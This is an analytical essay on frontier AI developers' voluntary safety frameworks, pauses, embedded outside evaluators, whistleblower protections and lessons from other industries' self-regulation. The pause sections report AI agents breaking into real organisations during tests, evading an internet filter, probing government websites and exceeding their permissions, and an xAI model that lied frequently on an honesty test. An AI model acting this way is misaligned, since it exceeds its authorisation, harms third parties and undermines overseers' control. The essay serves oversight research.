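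Google had promised to run new evaluations whenever an update brought a material improvement. That same month it updated the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3. The updated mode scored 84.6 percent on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that its evaluations of the older model still applied, and later that it had carried out additional ones. A week after the update, it published documentation for a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think was already running on that model.

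The case against xAI is the simplest. Its August 2025 framework ruled out releasing any model that lied more than half the time on a particular honesty test. A week later, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time on that test. The company said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

Gallagher works for a group that campaigns against weak safety policies, and does not claim that any of these releases hurt anyone. OpenAI's and Google's explanations might be right. But in all three cases, the company that wanted to release the model also decided what its rule meant, and nobody else could settle the dispute before release.

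### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once contained the firmest promise any developer had made. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version, from September 2023, grouped safeguards into "AI Safety Levels" and committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic said, as quoted by PC Gamer, that the system required it "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its safety procedures.

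Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 without that promise. It separates what the company recommends for the whole industry from what it will do itself. It also adds a safety roadmap, risk reports, external reviews of those reports, and an appendix on competitors. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

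Suppose a new model reached a dangerous level in March, and Anthropic could not have the right safeguards ready until June. Anthropic would have had to wait under the old policy, but the new one allows it to continue if a rival is close behind.

Anthropic attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, in a statement to Business Insider that Firstpost quoted. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company could not make promises on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) also said when it announced the new version that it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

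Karnofsky's explanation is the most interesting because it would hold even if none of Anthropic's rivals cut corners. If finding a dangerous ability means stopping work for months, the testers have a strong reason not to find one. Anthropic may report its models' abilities more honestly if an alarming result has milder consequences for the company. But any rule that costs money creates some of this pressure, and Anthropic might have reduced it by having outsiders run the tests, without giving up the pause.

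Critics of self-regulation had expected Anthropic's other explanation. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors and compute suppliers would not tolerate promises that reduced their returns. They were right about the policy, but Anthropic blamed its competitors and the lack of regulation, and nobody has shown that an investor asked for the change.

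Anthropic withdrew a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its word. That is a little too harsh, because Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop important commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But outsiders cannot rely much on a promise that a company may withdraw just when keeping it becomes difficult, and many of them had thought this one was firmer than it was.

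Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. A company should correct its rules as it learns, so frequent revision is not necessarily a bad sign. But anyone checking whether Anthropic kept its promises first has to work out which of the nine versions applied.

Anthropic and OpenAI keep their voluntary frameworks separate from the documents they publish to comply with the law. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond current legal requirements. Gallagher complains that Anthropic's legal document is much thinner than its voluntary policy and attaches no binding safeguards to its risk levels. The detailed promises are therefore the easiest for a company to change.

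### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI had already made its own framework depend partly on what other developers did. In April 2025 it announced that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Until then, the safeguards a model needed had depended on what that model could do. OpenAI presented the change as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape", and promised that before making any such adjustment it would:

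- rigorously confirm that the risks had really changed
- publicly acknowledge that it was making an adjustment
- assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- still keep its safeguards "more protective", presumably than the rival's.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's exception drew immediate criticism. It is narrower than Anthropic's because a fast competitor alone is not enough to trigger it and because OpenAI must publicly announce any adjustment it makes. OpenAI does not appear to have announced one, so it has probably never used the exception.

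The third condition is weaker than it looks. Suppose a rival releases a model that helps criminals write malicious software, with few safeguards. Criminals who can already use that model would gain little from a second one, so OpenAI could honestly conclude that relaxing its own safeguards would hardly increase the overall risk. A third developer could then conclude the same. If the first company later fixed its model, the criminals could switch to one of the others. The fourth condition limits the damage somewhat, but the least careful developer can still influence how careful OpenAI has to be.

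### When developers did stop

Developers have also stopped work when no promise clearly forced them to. OpenAI and Anthropic did so several times in the second half of 2026:

| Developer | What set it off | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | The Hugging Face incident | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August |
| OpenAI, August | Signs that GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks | Internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls | Not stated |
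| Anthropic, August | Apparently, break-ins by its own models during tests | Outside cyber tests and some riskier training | Several weeks for the training |
| OpenAI, September | An agent that got around internet restrictions | Most other work on its most capable models | Until OpenAI was confident it had better safeguards |
| OpenAI, September | Internal tests of GPT-6.1 Astra | The public release planned for October | No new date announced |
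| Anthropic, November | A wish to improve security and alignment | The main training run of its next model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August. It covered only reinforcement learning that was preparing models for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. Axios reported the pause along with OpenAI's plans to rewrite its safety rules. OpenAI was changing those rules because of the incident, so the pause was probably management's choice rather than something an existing rule required.

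The restrictions on Astra come closest to a framework working as intended. According to Reuters, OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the Critical level, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter controls. Its framework calls for safeguards during development at that level, so the company was at least acting in the spirit of its own rule, and it did so before it was sure. But the framework changed how OpenAI released the model more than whether it did. OpenAI formally classed Astra as Critical on 1 September and began to release it two days later, limiting its full cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

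Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, some of them dating back to April. A month later it said it had halted cyber tests run by outsiders and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Nothing in the revised policy is known to have required either step. The November delay also seems to have been the leaders' own choice. It is more striking because it affected the company's next main model and came nine months after Anthropic gave up its promise to pause.

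OpenAI's second pause was broader than its first. On 20 September, an agent in training got past a filter that was supposed to keep it off the internet and asked an outside chatbot a question. OpenAI stopped that training run. By 25 September it had said that it would also pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, so those models could not use software tools even for ordinary work inside the company. The Press Trust of India reported that the 20 September incident triggered the pause, while the Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. Here too, management seems to have made the decision.

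The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra is probably the best evidence that a developer will give up sales for safety. The model was due out in October. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed on 28 September, OpenAI held it back because it did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. OpenAI was hoping to raise a great deal of money at the time, and a new model would have helped. The safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent could have ordered the company to withhold the model, but is not known to have done so.

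OpenAI also had selfish reasons for caution, since such a model could have put off business customers, and another break-in would have brought it more trouble with the authorities. Outsiders can therefore learn little from the decision about what OpenAI would do with a model that worked well for customers and put only other people at risk.

Most of these pauses also came after something had gone wrong, although thresholds are meant to make developers act beforehand. The pauses were short enough for both companies to bear, so nobody yet knows how either would behave if safety required a year-long pause.

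Neither company named an outsider who had to agree before work could restart. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards, but published no test that they had to pass. By the end of November it had released another model, GPT-6.2. It may have trained that model largely before the pause, so the release does not show when the pause ended or what OpenAI had fixed by then.

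## Can outside evaluators and employees check a developer from within?

Outsiders could not judge whether OpenAI was ready to restart work on its most capable models without seeing records that only OpenAI held. OpenAI's staff could see many of those records, but the company could fire anyone who revealed too much.

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a developer, with access to its internal systems, records or staff. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit them in September. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei offered them access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised "employee-like access."

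### What does an evaluator need?

OpenAI has let independent groups examine early versions of its models since the launch of GPT-4. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that such testers often get limited access to the model, little information and not much time, which makes their results less reliable. Even unlimited access to a finished model would not have revealed that a team at OpenAI had seen agents reaching the internet in May.

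An evaluator needs enough expertise to notice when a test has gone wrong, and enough access to find problems it wasn't asked to look for. It also needs funding that doesn't depend on pleasing the developer, and the freedom to publish. Somebody must also be obliged to act on the results, because otherwise the developer can ignore even an alarming report.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, is the nearest thing to an agreed standard. Its signatories set five conditions:

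1. Evaluators keep full editorial control. Developers do not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on what they find.
2. Each developer admits several groups with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
3. Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. They can speak directly to the board and can publish their evidence after a time-limited redaction process, which covers only matters such as trade secrets, privacy and security.
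4. Evaluators have protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unwelcome finding.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees doing similar work, including private conversations with staff, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other outsiders.

Some of the signatories work for METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which evaluate models and would benefit from these conditions. They signed in a personal capacity, alongside many academics with less to gain. The conditions don't require anyone to act on a finding. Direct contact with the board helps because the board can overrule executives, but it can also read a report and do nothing. The signatories wanted such conditions written into rules and enforced, and described embedded evaluation as an addition to other oversight.

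### What did Anthropic and OpenAI agree to?

The negotiations were harder than the pledges suggested. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, cites two unnamed people who said that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having lab employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information and was not asking to approve whole reports.

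By 8 October Anthropic had apparently become more flexible, and a week later it announced its agreement with METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the main terms. OpenAI announced agreements with four groups on 16 November. The most detailed information concerns Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes it at length.

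| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | A defined assignment for each group |
| Team and duration | Six people; no end date reported | Apollo: six people for four months |
| Contact with staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague working on risk | Apollo: pre-approved staff; it must involve OpenAI before talking in depth to others |
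| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Apollo: whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance; METR may publicly dispute the cuts | Confidential information, including evidence; Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo will publish two reports; it can use what staff say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can prove it independently |
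| Payment | METR accepts none | METR accepts none; the other groups' terms have not been reported |

Anthropic has largely kept Amodei's promise in METR's case. The six evaluators have company computers and desks, and see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see. The main exception is the models' design. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries about leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies, though Anthropic says it tries to share design details when there is a strong enough reason.

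Anthropic's other evaluators have much weaker rights. The company has three levels of access, and only METR has the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit at the lowest level, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic told Reuters that it keeps this right while new evaluators learn how its models work. Requiring approval is understandable for technical secrets, but readers of a favourable SecureBio report will not know whether Anthropic would have approved an unfavourable one.

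Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI firm owned by the consultancy Accenture. Accenture and Anthropic announced a large commercial partnership in December 2025, so Faculty seems to fail the Forum's first condition.

OpenAI gave each of its four groups a separate job, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes:

- Apollo will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
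- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. OpenAI also intends to have it assess the systems that monitor models.
- Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of its models' alignment.
- Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models, will help to monitor and debug training runs.

OpenAI does better than Anthropic on the Forum's second condition, since it signed up four groups at once. But Goodfire's work looks more like consulting than auditing. OpenAI says its own researchers are the main audience for that work, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz mentions a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. The refusal counts in favour of Goodfire's independence, but an auditor that might sell itself to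 the company it is auditing has a conflict of interest.

### Is this employee-level access?

Critics think OpenAI's programme falls well short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. Mother Jones found a footnote in which OpenAI conceded that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR proposed in October.

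OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and ask the company to confirm things they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors had deep access to the tools and models that mattered most for judging its safety claims.

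This is a fair defence of what the assessors can do on their own assignments. METR, for example, can test versions of a model from different points in its training, read records of what the model did, and set its own priorities within the agreed limits. Many ordinary employees probably see less of that training run than METR will. The lack of a common standard is a weaker excuse, because Altman set one himself when he compared the evaluators to employees. OpenAI also presented the agreements as supporting its commitments under the White House accord, which requires much less.

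The restrictions on conversation matter more than they might seem to. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, and that an auditor with a million documents can get as little done as one with none. An assessor reading the records of a later training run would probably not learn of the warnings at OpenAI in May, but someone on the team that saw them could mention them over lunch. Under Apollo's terms, an employee not on the approved list could still approach the assessors, but OpenAI would have to know before they discussed anything of substance, so an employee who thought managers had ignored a warning might keep quiet.

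### What have evaluators found so far?

Neither embedded programme seems to have produced a report yet, but evaluators with less formal access have published findings unwelcome to the developer. In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating AI research was low. METR (2026) reviewed this argument in May and found that the report did not adequately support the conclusion. METR then reviewed the changes Anthropic planned to make, so its criticism appears to have had some effect on what Anthropic wrote, though it did not require Anthropic to change how it used the model.

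A larger study followed on 5 November, after METR had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said this work began well before the embedded programme and was separate from it, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

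This finding was awkward for a company whose chief executive was calling for a slowdown, and it came out shortly before the share sale. Anthropic let METR publish it, which is good evidence that METR could reach its own conclusions. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, according to METR, Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than was ideal.

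McCandlish accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. Both reasons may be sincere, but they are hard to separate because information that helps a rival make more dangerous models also helps it win customers. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, had predicted in September that redactions would be a political and commercial question rather than a technical one.

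Based on her reading of the report and Anthropic's safety framework, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had already crossed the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, which it had told investors it might soon reach (quoted in Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR's access allows it to disagree in public, but Anthropic decides whether the threshold applies, and nobody has to act on METR's findings.

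### Can an evaluator get too close?

METR seems fairly independent financially. Donations fund its work, and METR's *Featured Research* states that it takes no compensation for these evaluations, though developers have given it access to their models and free use of them. But a group that studies frontier models can do much less if developers stop giving it access.

METR and Redwood Research acknowledged that fear of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had shaped their decisions about drafting and redaction in their report on the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI first planned to have them on site for two days, which became six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. According to The Indian Express, they changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response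 to OpenAI's comments, though they said that OpenAI's redactions had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

They were honest to say so, and they may have been right to worry, since a harsher report might have led other developers to investigate their next incident in private. But a developer that can refuse to invite an evaluator back has some influence over the evaluator, even if it never asks for a change. The Forum's fourth condition covers lawsuits and lost funding, but it would not protect METR from losing its access to the developer.

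Evaluators may also become fond of the people they work with. Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge, go to the Friday drinks and find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Yet Chiodo also says that auditors need access to people above all. Rotating the evaluators might help, but new ones would have to spend time learning how the company works. As a different precaution, Anthropic and METR keep the embedded team's work separate even from METR colleagues who deal with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also makes it hard for anyone at METR outside the team to tell whether the team has become too friendly with Anthropic.

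Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The most important difference is that bank examiners work for the regulator. A bank doesn't choose them and can't dismiss them, and if they find something dangerous, the regulator can order the bank to fix it. Anthropic chose METR, which has no employer that can order Anthropic to fix a problem.

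Outside teams are also small compared with the labs they examine. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier lab. He sells security services, but the Hugging Face investigation supports his point. Its three investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they admitted that the agents had much worse judgement than people.

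### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on whether it matters who chooses and pays an auditor comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where many factories had to choose and pay an outside auditor to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

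Their two-year experiment covered 473 factories. They chose about half of these at random for a new system, and left the rest under the old one. The new system differed in several ways:

- The factory's auditor was assigned at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- A second team went back to some factories, also chosen at random, and repeated the auditor's measurements.
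- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings proved accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles such as soot). Repeat measurements showed the true figure was 59 percent. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to pass a factory that had broken a pollution limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one. Factories also cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth of the typical variation between factories. Most of the cuts came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator. Duflo and colleagues tested the changes to the audit system as a package, so their main results do not show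 how much each change contributed.

AI developers choose their evaluators much as the factories chose their auditors, and the experiment shows that the same auditor can behave quite differently when the company being audited has less influence. However, METR and OpenAI's other assessors do not need a developer's fee to stay in business, as a factory's auditor might, and nobody has shown that an AI evaluator falsified a finding.

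Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. Developers could pay into a fund, and an independent body could spend it on evaluations. This would help paid evaluators such as Faculty more than METR, which already refuses payment. The equivalent protection for METR would be a central body that decided which evaluators got access, so that no developer could punish a critical report by cutting off access.

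Random assignment is harder because it needs interchangeable auditors. Any competent engineer can measure smoke from a chimney, but Goodfire cannot replace SecureBio on biological weapons. Chiodo thinks that an audit team needs experts to match every role on the development team, and few organisations could supply one. Until more can, a lottery would work better for choosing what to examine, such as which training run METR looks at next, than for choosing who examines it. This would at least stop a developer from steering evaluators towards its best-run project.

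Repeat checks would also be less informative for AI than for pollution. Two teams measuring emissions from the same chimney should get about the same result, which can be compared with a legal limit. No comparable measurement exists for whether a model is safe. A second group could repeat some of METR's tests at Anthropic or read a random sample of the same records, which might expose careless or biased work. But if the tests were poor, both groups could reach the same wrong conclusion.

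The regulator is the part of the experiment most clearly missing from AI. The dirtiest factories had a reason to clean up when honest readings began to reach an authority that could punish them. Even an honest report on Anthropic or OpenAI goes only to the company and the public, unless a law makes someone responsible for acting on it.

### Can employees warn the public?

Employees often know about a problem before any evaluator does. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind asked for a right to warn people about such problems. In an open letter quoted in Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* (2024), they said confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring those concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help much because they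 focus on illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried the employees were legal.

The open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" called on AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that banned criticism over risks, and to create an anonymous way for employees to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. It said employees should be free to go public until such a channel existed. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and a safety committee, and that it had to protect its technology from people who might misuse it.

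California granted part of this request in SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026. The law protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting that it has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, if they have reasonable cause to believe this, even if they turn out to be wrong. The law defines a catastrophe roughly as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

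If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and brief their officers and directors every quarter.

The law is narrower than the letter's signatories wanted. An employee may report to the state attorney general, to a federal authority, or to people inside the company with the power to investigate or fix the problem. Newspapers and evaluators such as METR are not on that list. The law protects employees, so it probably does not cover the outsiders embedded in a developer's offices.

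### Why did OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers?

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident.

The researchers gave a different account. In a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he had lost his job because of how he communicated with METR. He said nobody explained what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. He had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation, so talking to METR was his job. He believed OpenAI really fired him because he had spent months warning that the company was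 losing the ability to monitor what its agents were thinking.

Balesni said he was told in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that he took this as an accusation of leaking company secrets, which he denied. Wang wrote that people still at OpenAI would conclude they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders.

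OpenAI's research leaders responded on 9 October in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026). They said a thorough investigation had found a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described. They denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for that. They did not publish their evidence, saying they generally keep employment matters private.

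Neither side has published enough to settle the dispute, and both could be partly right. Korbak might have told METR something he was supposed to clear with somebody first, while reasonably thinking his job allowed it. Written reasons, the findings of the investigation, or evidence of how OpenAI treated other employees who made similar mistakes would help show whether the company applied an ordinary rule or used it as an excuse.

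SB 53 might not protect the researchers even if their account is accurate. The law does not cover telling METR about a danger. Korbak's warnings inside the company might qualify if he raised them with the right people and had reasonable cause to think the danger was serious enough, but he would also have to show that they contributed to his dismissal.

Balesni and Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. Instead, OpenAI signed an agreement with METR about six weeks later. But the dismissals may still make embedded evaluation less useful. An employee who has watched three colleagues lose their jobs after working with outsiders has a reason to tell assessors as little as possible, even if OpenAI's explanation is true.

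Clear written rules on what staff may tell evaluators would reduce this fear. Anthropic has partly done this by letting its staff treat METR's team as colleagues, except for a few listed categories of information. With a similar rule at OpenAI, Korbak would have known what he could tell METR, and OpenAI could have told him which category he had disclosed without revealing the information itself.

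## When has self-regulation worked in other industries?

An evaluator or employee who finds a problem at an AI developer still needs someone with the power to get it fixed. Chemical makers, nuclear operators, stockbrokers and aircraft manufacturers have all policed themselves to some degree, long enough for researchers and official investigators to see the results.

### Chemicals: promises without penalties

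In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of Union Carbide, but distrust spread to the whole industry. In 1988 the main American trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to accept the programme's principles and follow its codes on matters such as preventing pollution and running plants safely. Members assessed their own progress, and the association did little to punish those that fell behind.

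Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). American factories must report their releases of listed toxic chemicals to the government. King and Lenox used these reports to follow about 3,600 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They gave more weight to more toxic chemicals and judged each plant against others of similar size in the same line of business. They then compared the association's members with companies that had not joined.

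Members improved their relative performance more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox attribute this to companies being able to join for their reputation and leave the hard work to others, because nobody would expel them.

Companies chose whether to join, so the study can't prove that the programme slowed members' pollution cuts. It also didn't measure accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, estimated that Responsible Care substantially reduced accidents at members' plants. The results may differ because an explosion damages the whole industry's reputation, while few people notice when a plant cuts its emissions too slowly.

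### Nuclear power: hostages of each other

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 frightened the companies that ran America's other reactors, because another accident anywhere might have closed all of them. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within the year. Joseph Rees, a political scientist, described their position in the title of his 1994 book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*.

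INPO sends a team to each plant every year or two, including experienced staff on loan from other companies. They spend about two weeks watching people work and then help grade the plant. INPO keeps the grades from the public, but in Rees's account it revealed them each year to a room full of the industry's chief executives. An executive whose plant did badly had to face people who knew what the grade meant and whose own businesses he was endangering.

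Financial pressure added to the embarrassment. The companies' mutual insurer required its members to belong to INPO and considered their grades when setting premiums. Federal law also makes all reactor operators contribute if an accident at one plant costs more than its private insurance covers. That insurance covers only $500 million per policy, according to Thomas (2026) in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*.

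Peer pressure was not always enough. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much response from its owner, Philadelphia Electric. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then sent the company a scathing assessment of its management, and its two top executives soon left. Rees concluded that INPO drew much of its authority from the regulator, which could close a plant that ignored its peers.

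Emergency shutdowns and other warning signs became much rarer after 1980. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the commission tightened its rules in the same years, and no group of American reactors stayed outside INPO for comparison. The system has also missed problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole almost through the reactor's steel lid. Neither INPO nor the commission had noticed it in time.

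### Securities: private rules with public approval

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that regulates American stockbrokers. This is supervised self-regulation, since FINRA answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Brokerage firms that deal with the public have to join. FINRA has more than 3,000 members, whose fees pay for its $1.3 billion budget.

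FINRA writes most of the detailed rules on how brokers treat customers, supervise staff and keep records. As Thomas explains, a major rule change goes to the SEC for public comment and approval, which often takes a few months. A minor one can take effect at once, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse it. FINRA inspects its members and can fine them, suspend them or bar them from the business. Members can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

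Critics of self-regulation can point to many failures, including some in the securities industry. In 1994 two economists noticed that Nasdaq dealers hardly ever quoted many large stocks in odd eighths of a dollar. That kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at customers' expense. FINRA's predecessor both ran Nasdaq and policed its dealers. The SEC responded by requiring the predecessor to put more outsiders on its board, including members of the public. Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of Nasdaq, later ran an enormous fraud from a firm that belonged to FINRA. Both FINRA and the SEC missed it, although the SEC had received several detailed complaints.

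FINRA also lets many offenders stay in the business. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used FINRA's public records and found that about 7 percent of advisers had a record of misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but many of those found work at another firm within a year. That is a poor result for a body that can ban people. Still, the researchers could count offenders only because FINRA publishes its records, and the AI industry has no comparable public records.

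### Aviation: when the manufacturer checks itself

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases, new software relying on a single faulty sensor reading had repeatedly pushed the nose down. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the plane, but it had delegated much of the work to Boeing's own employees, who acted on the agency's behalf.

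The House transportation committee's 2020 final report on the Boeing 737 MAX crashes describes a simulator test from years earlier, in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the flight-control software activated unexpectedly. The pilot judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Several Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about this but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees in this role, 39 percent of respondents said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

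A panel of experts from ten aviation authorities found in 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about the software to assess it independently. The Transportation Department's inspector general reached a similar conclusion in 2021, after finding that key FAA engineers did not know how much more powerful Boeing had made the software during development.

In 2020, another official committee, appointed by the transportation secretary, defended delegation. It argued that the system had helped make flying extremely safe and that the FAA could not do all the work itself. Congress seems to have agreed in part. It kept delegation, but gave the FAA more say over which company employees could do the work and introduced penalties for managers who interfere with them.

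The FAA had the legal power to refuse to certify the 737 MAX, but it lacked information that people inside Boeing already had. OpenAI's leaders had the same problem when they let tests resume in July.

### The conditions for success

These cases differ in five respects that seem to matter:

| | Chemicals, 1990s | Nuclear power | Securities | 737 MAX | Frontier AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
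| Compulsory? | No | In practice, through insurance | By law | By law | No |
| Sanctions | Hardly any | Embarrassment, higher premiums | Fines, suspension, bans | No certificate, no sales | None from the industry |
| Measurable performance | Emissions | Emergency shutdowns, equipment failures | Complaints, misconduct records | Hard to judge before a crash | Poor |
| Does one member's accident hurt the rest? | Somewhat | Severely | Somewhat | Little; a rival may gain | Little so far |
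| Credible public regulator | Not behind the codes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but badly informed | Not yet |

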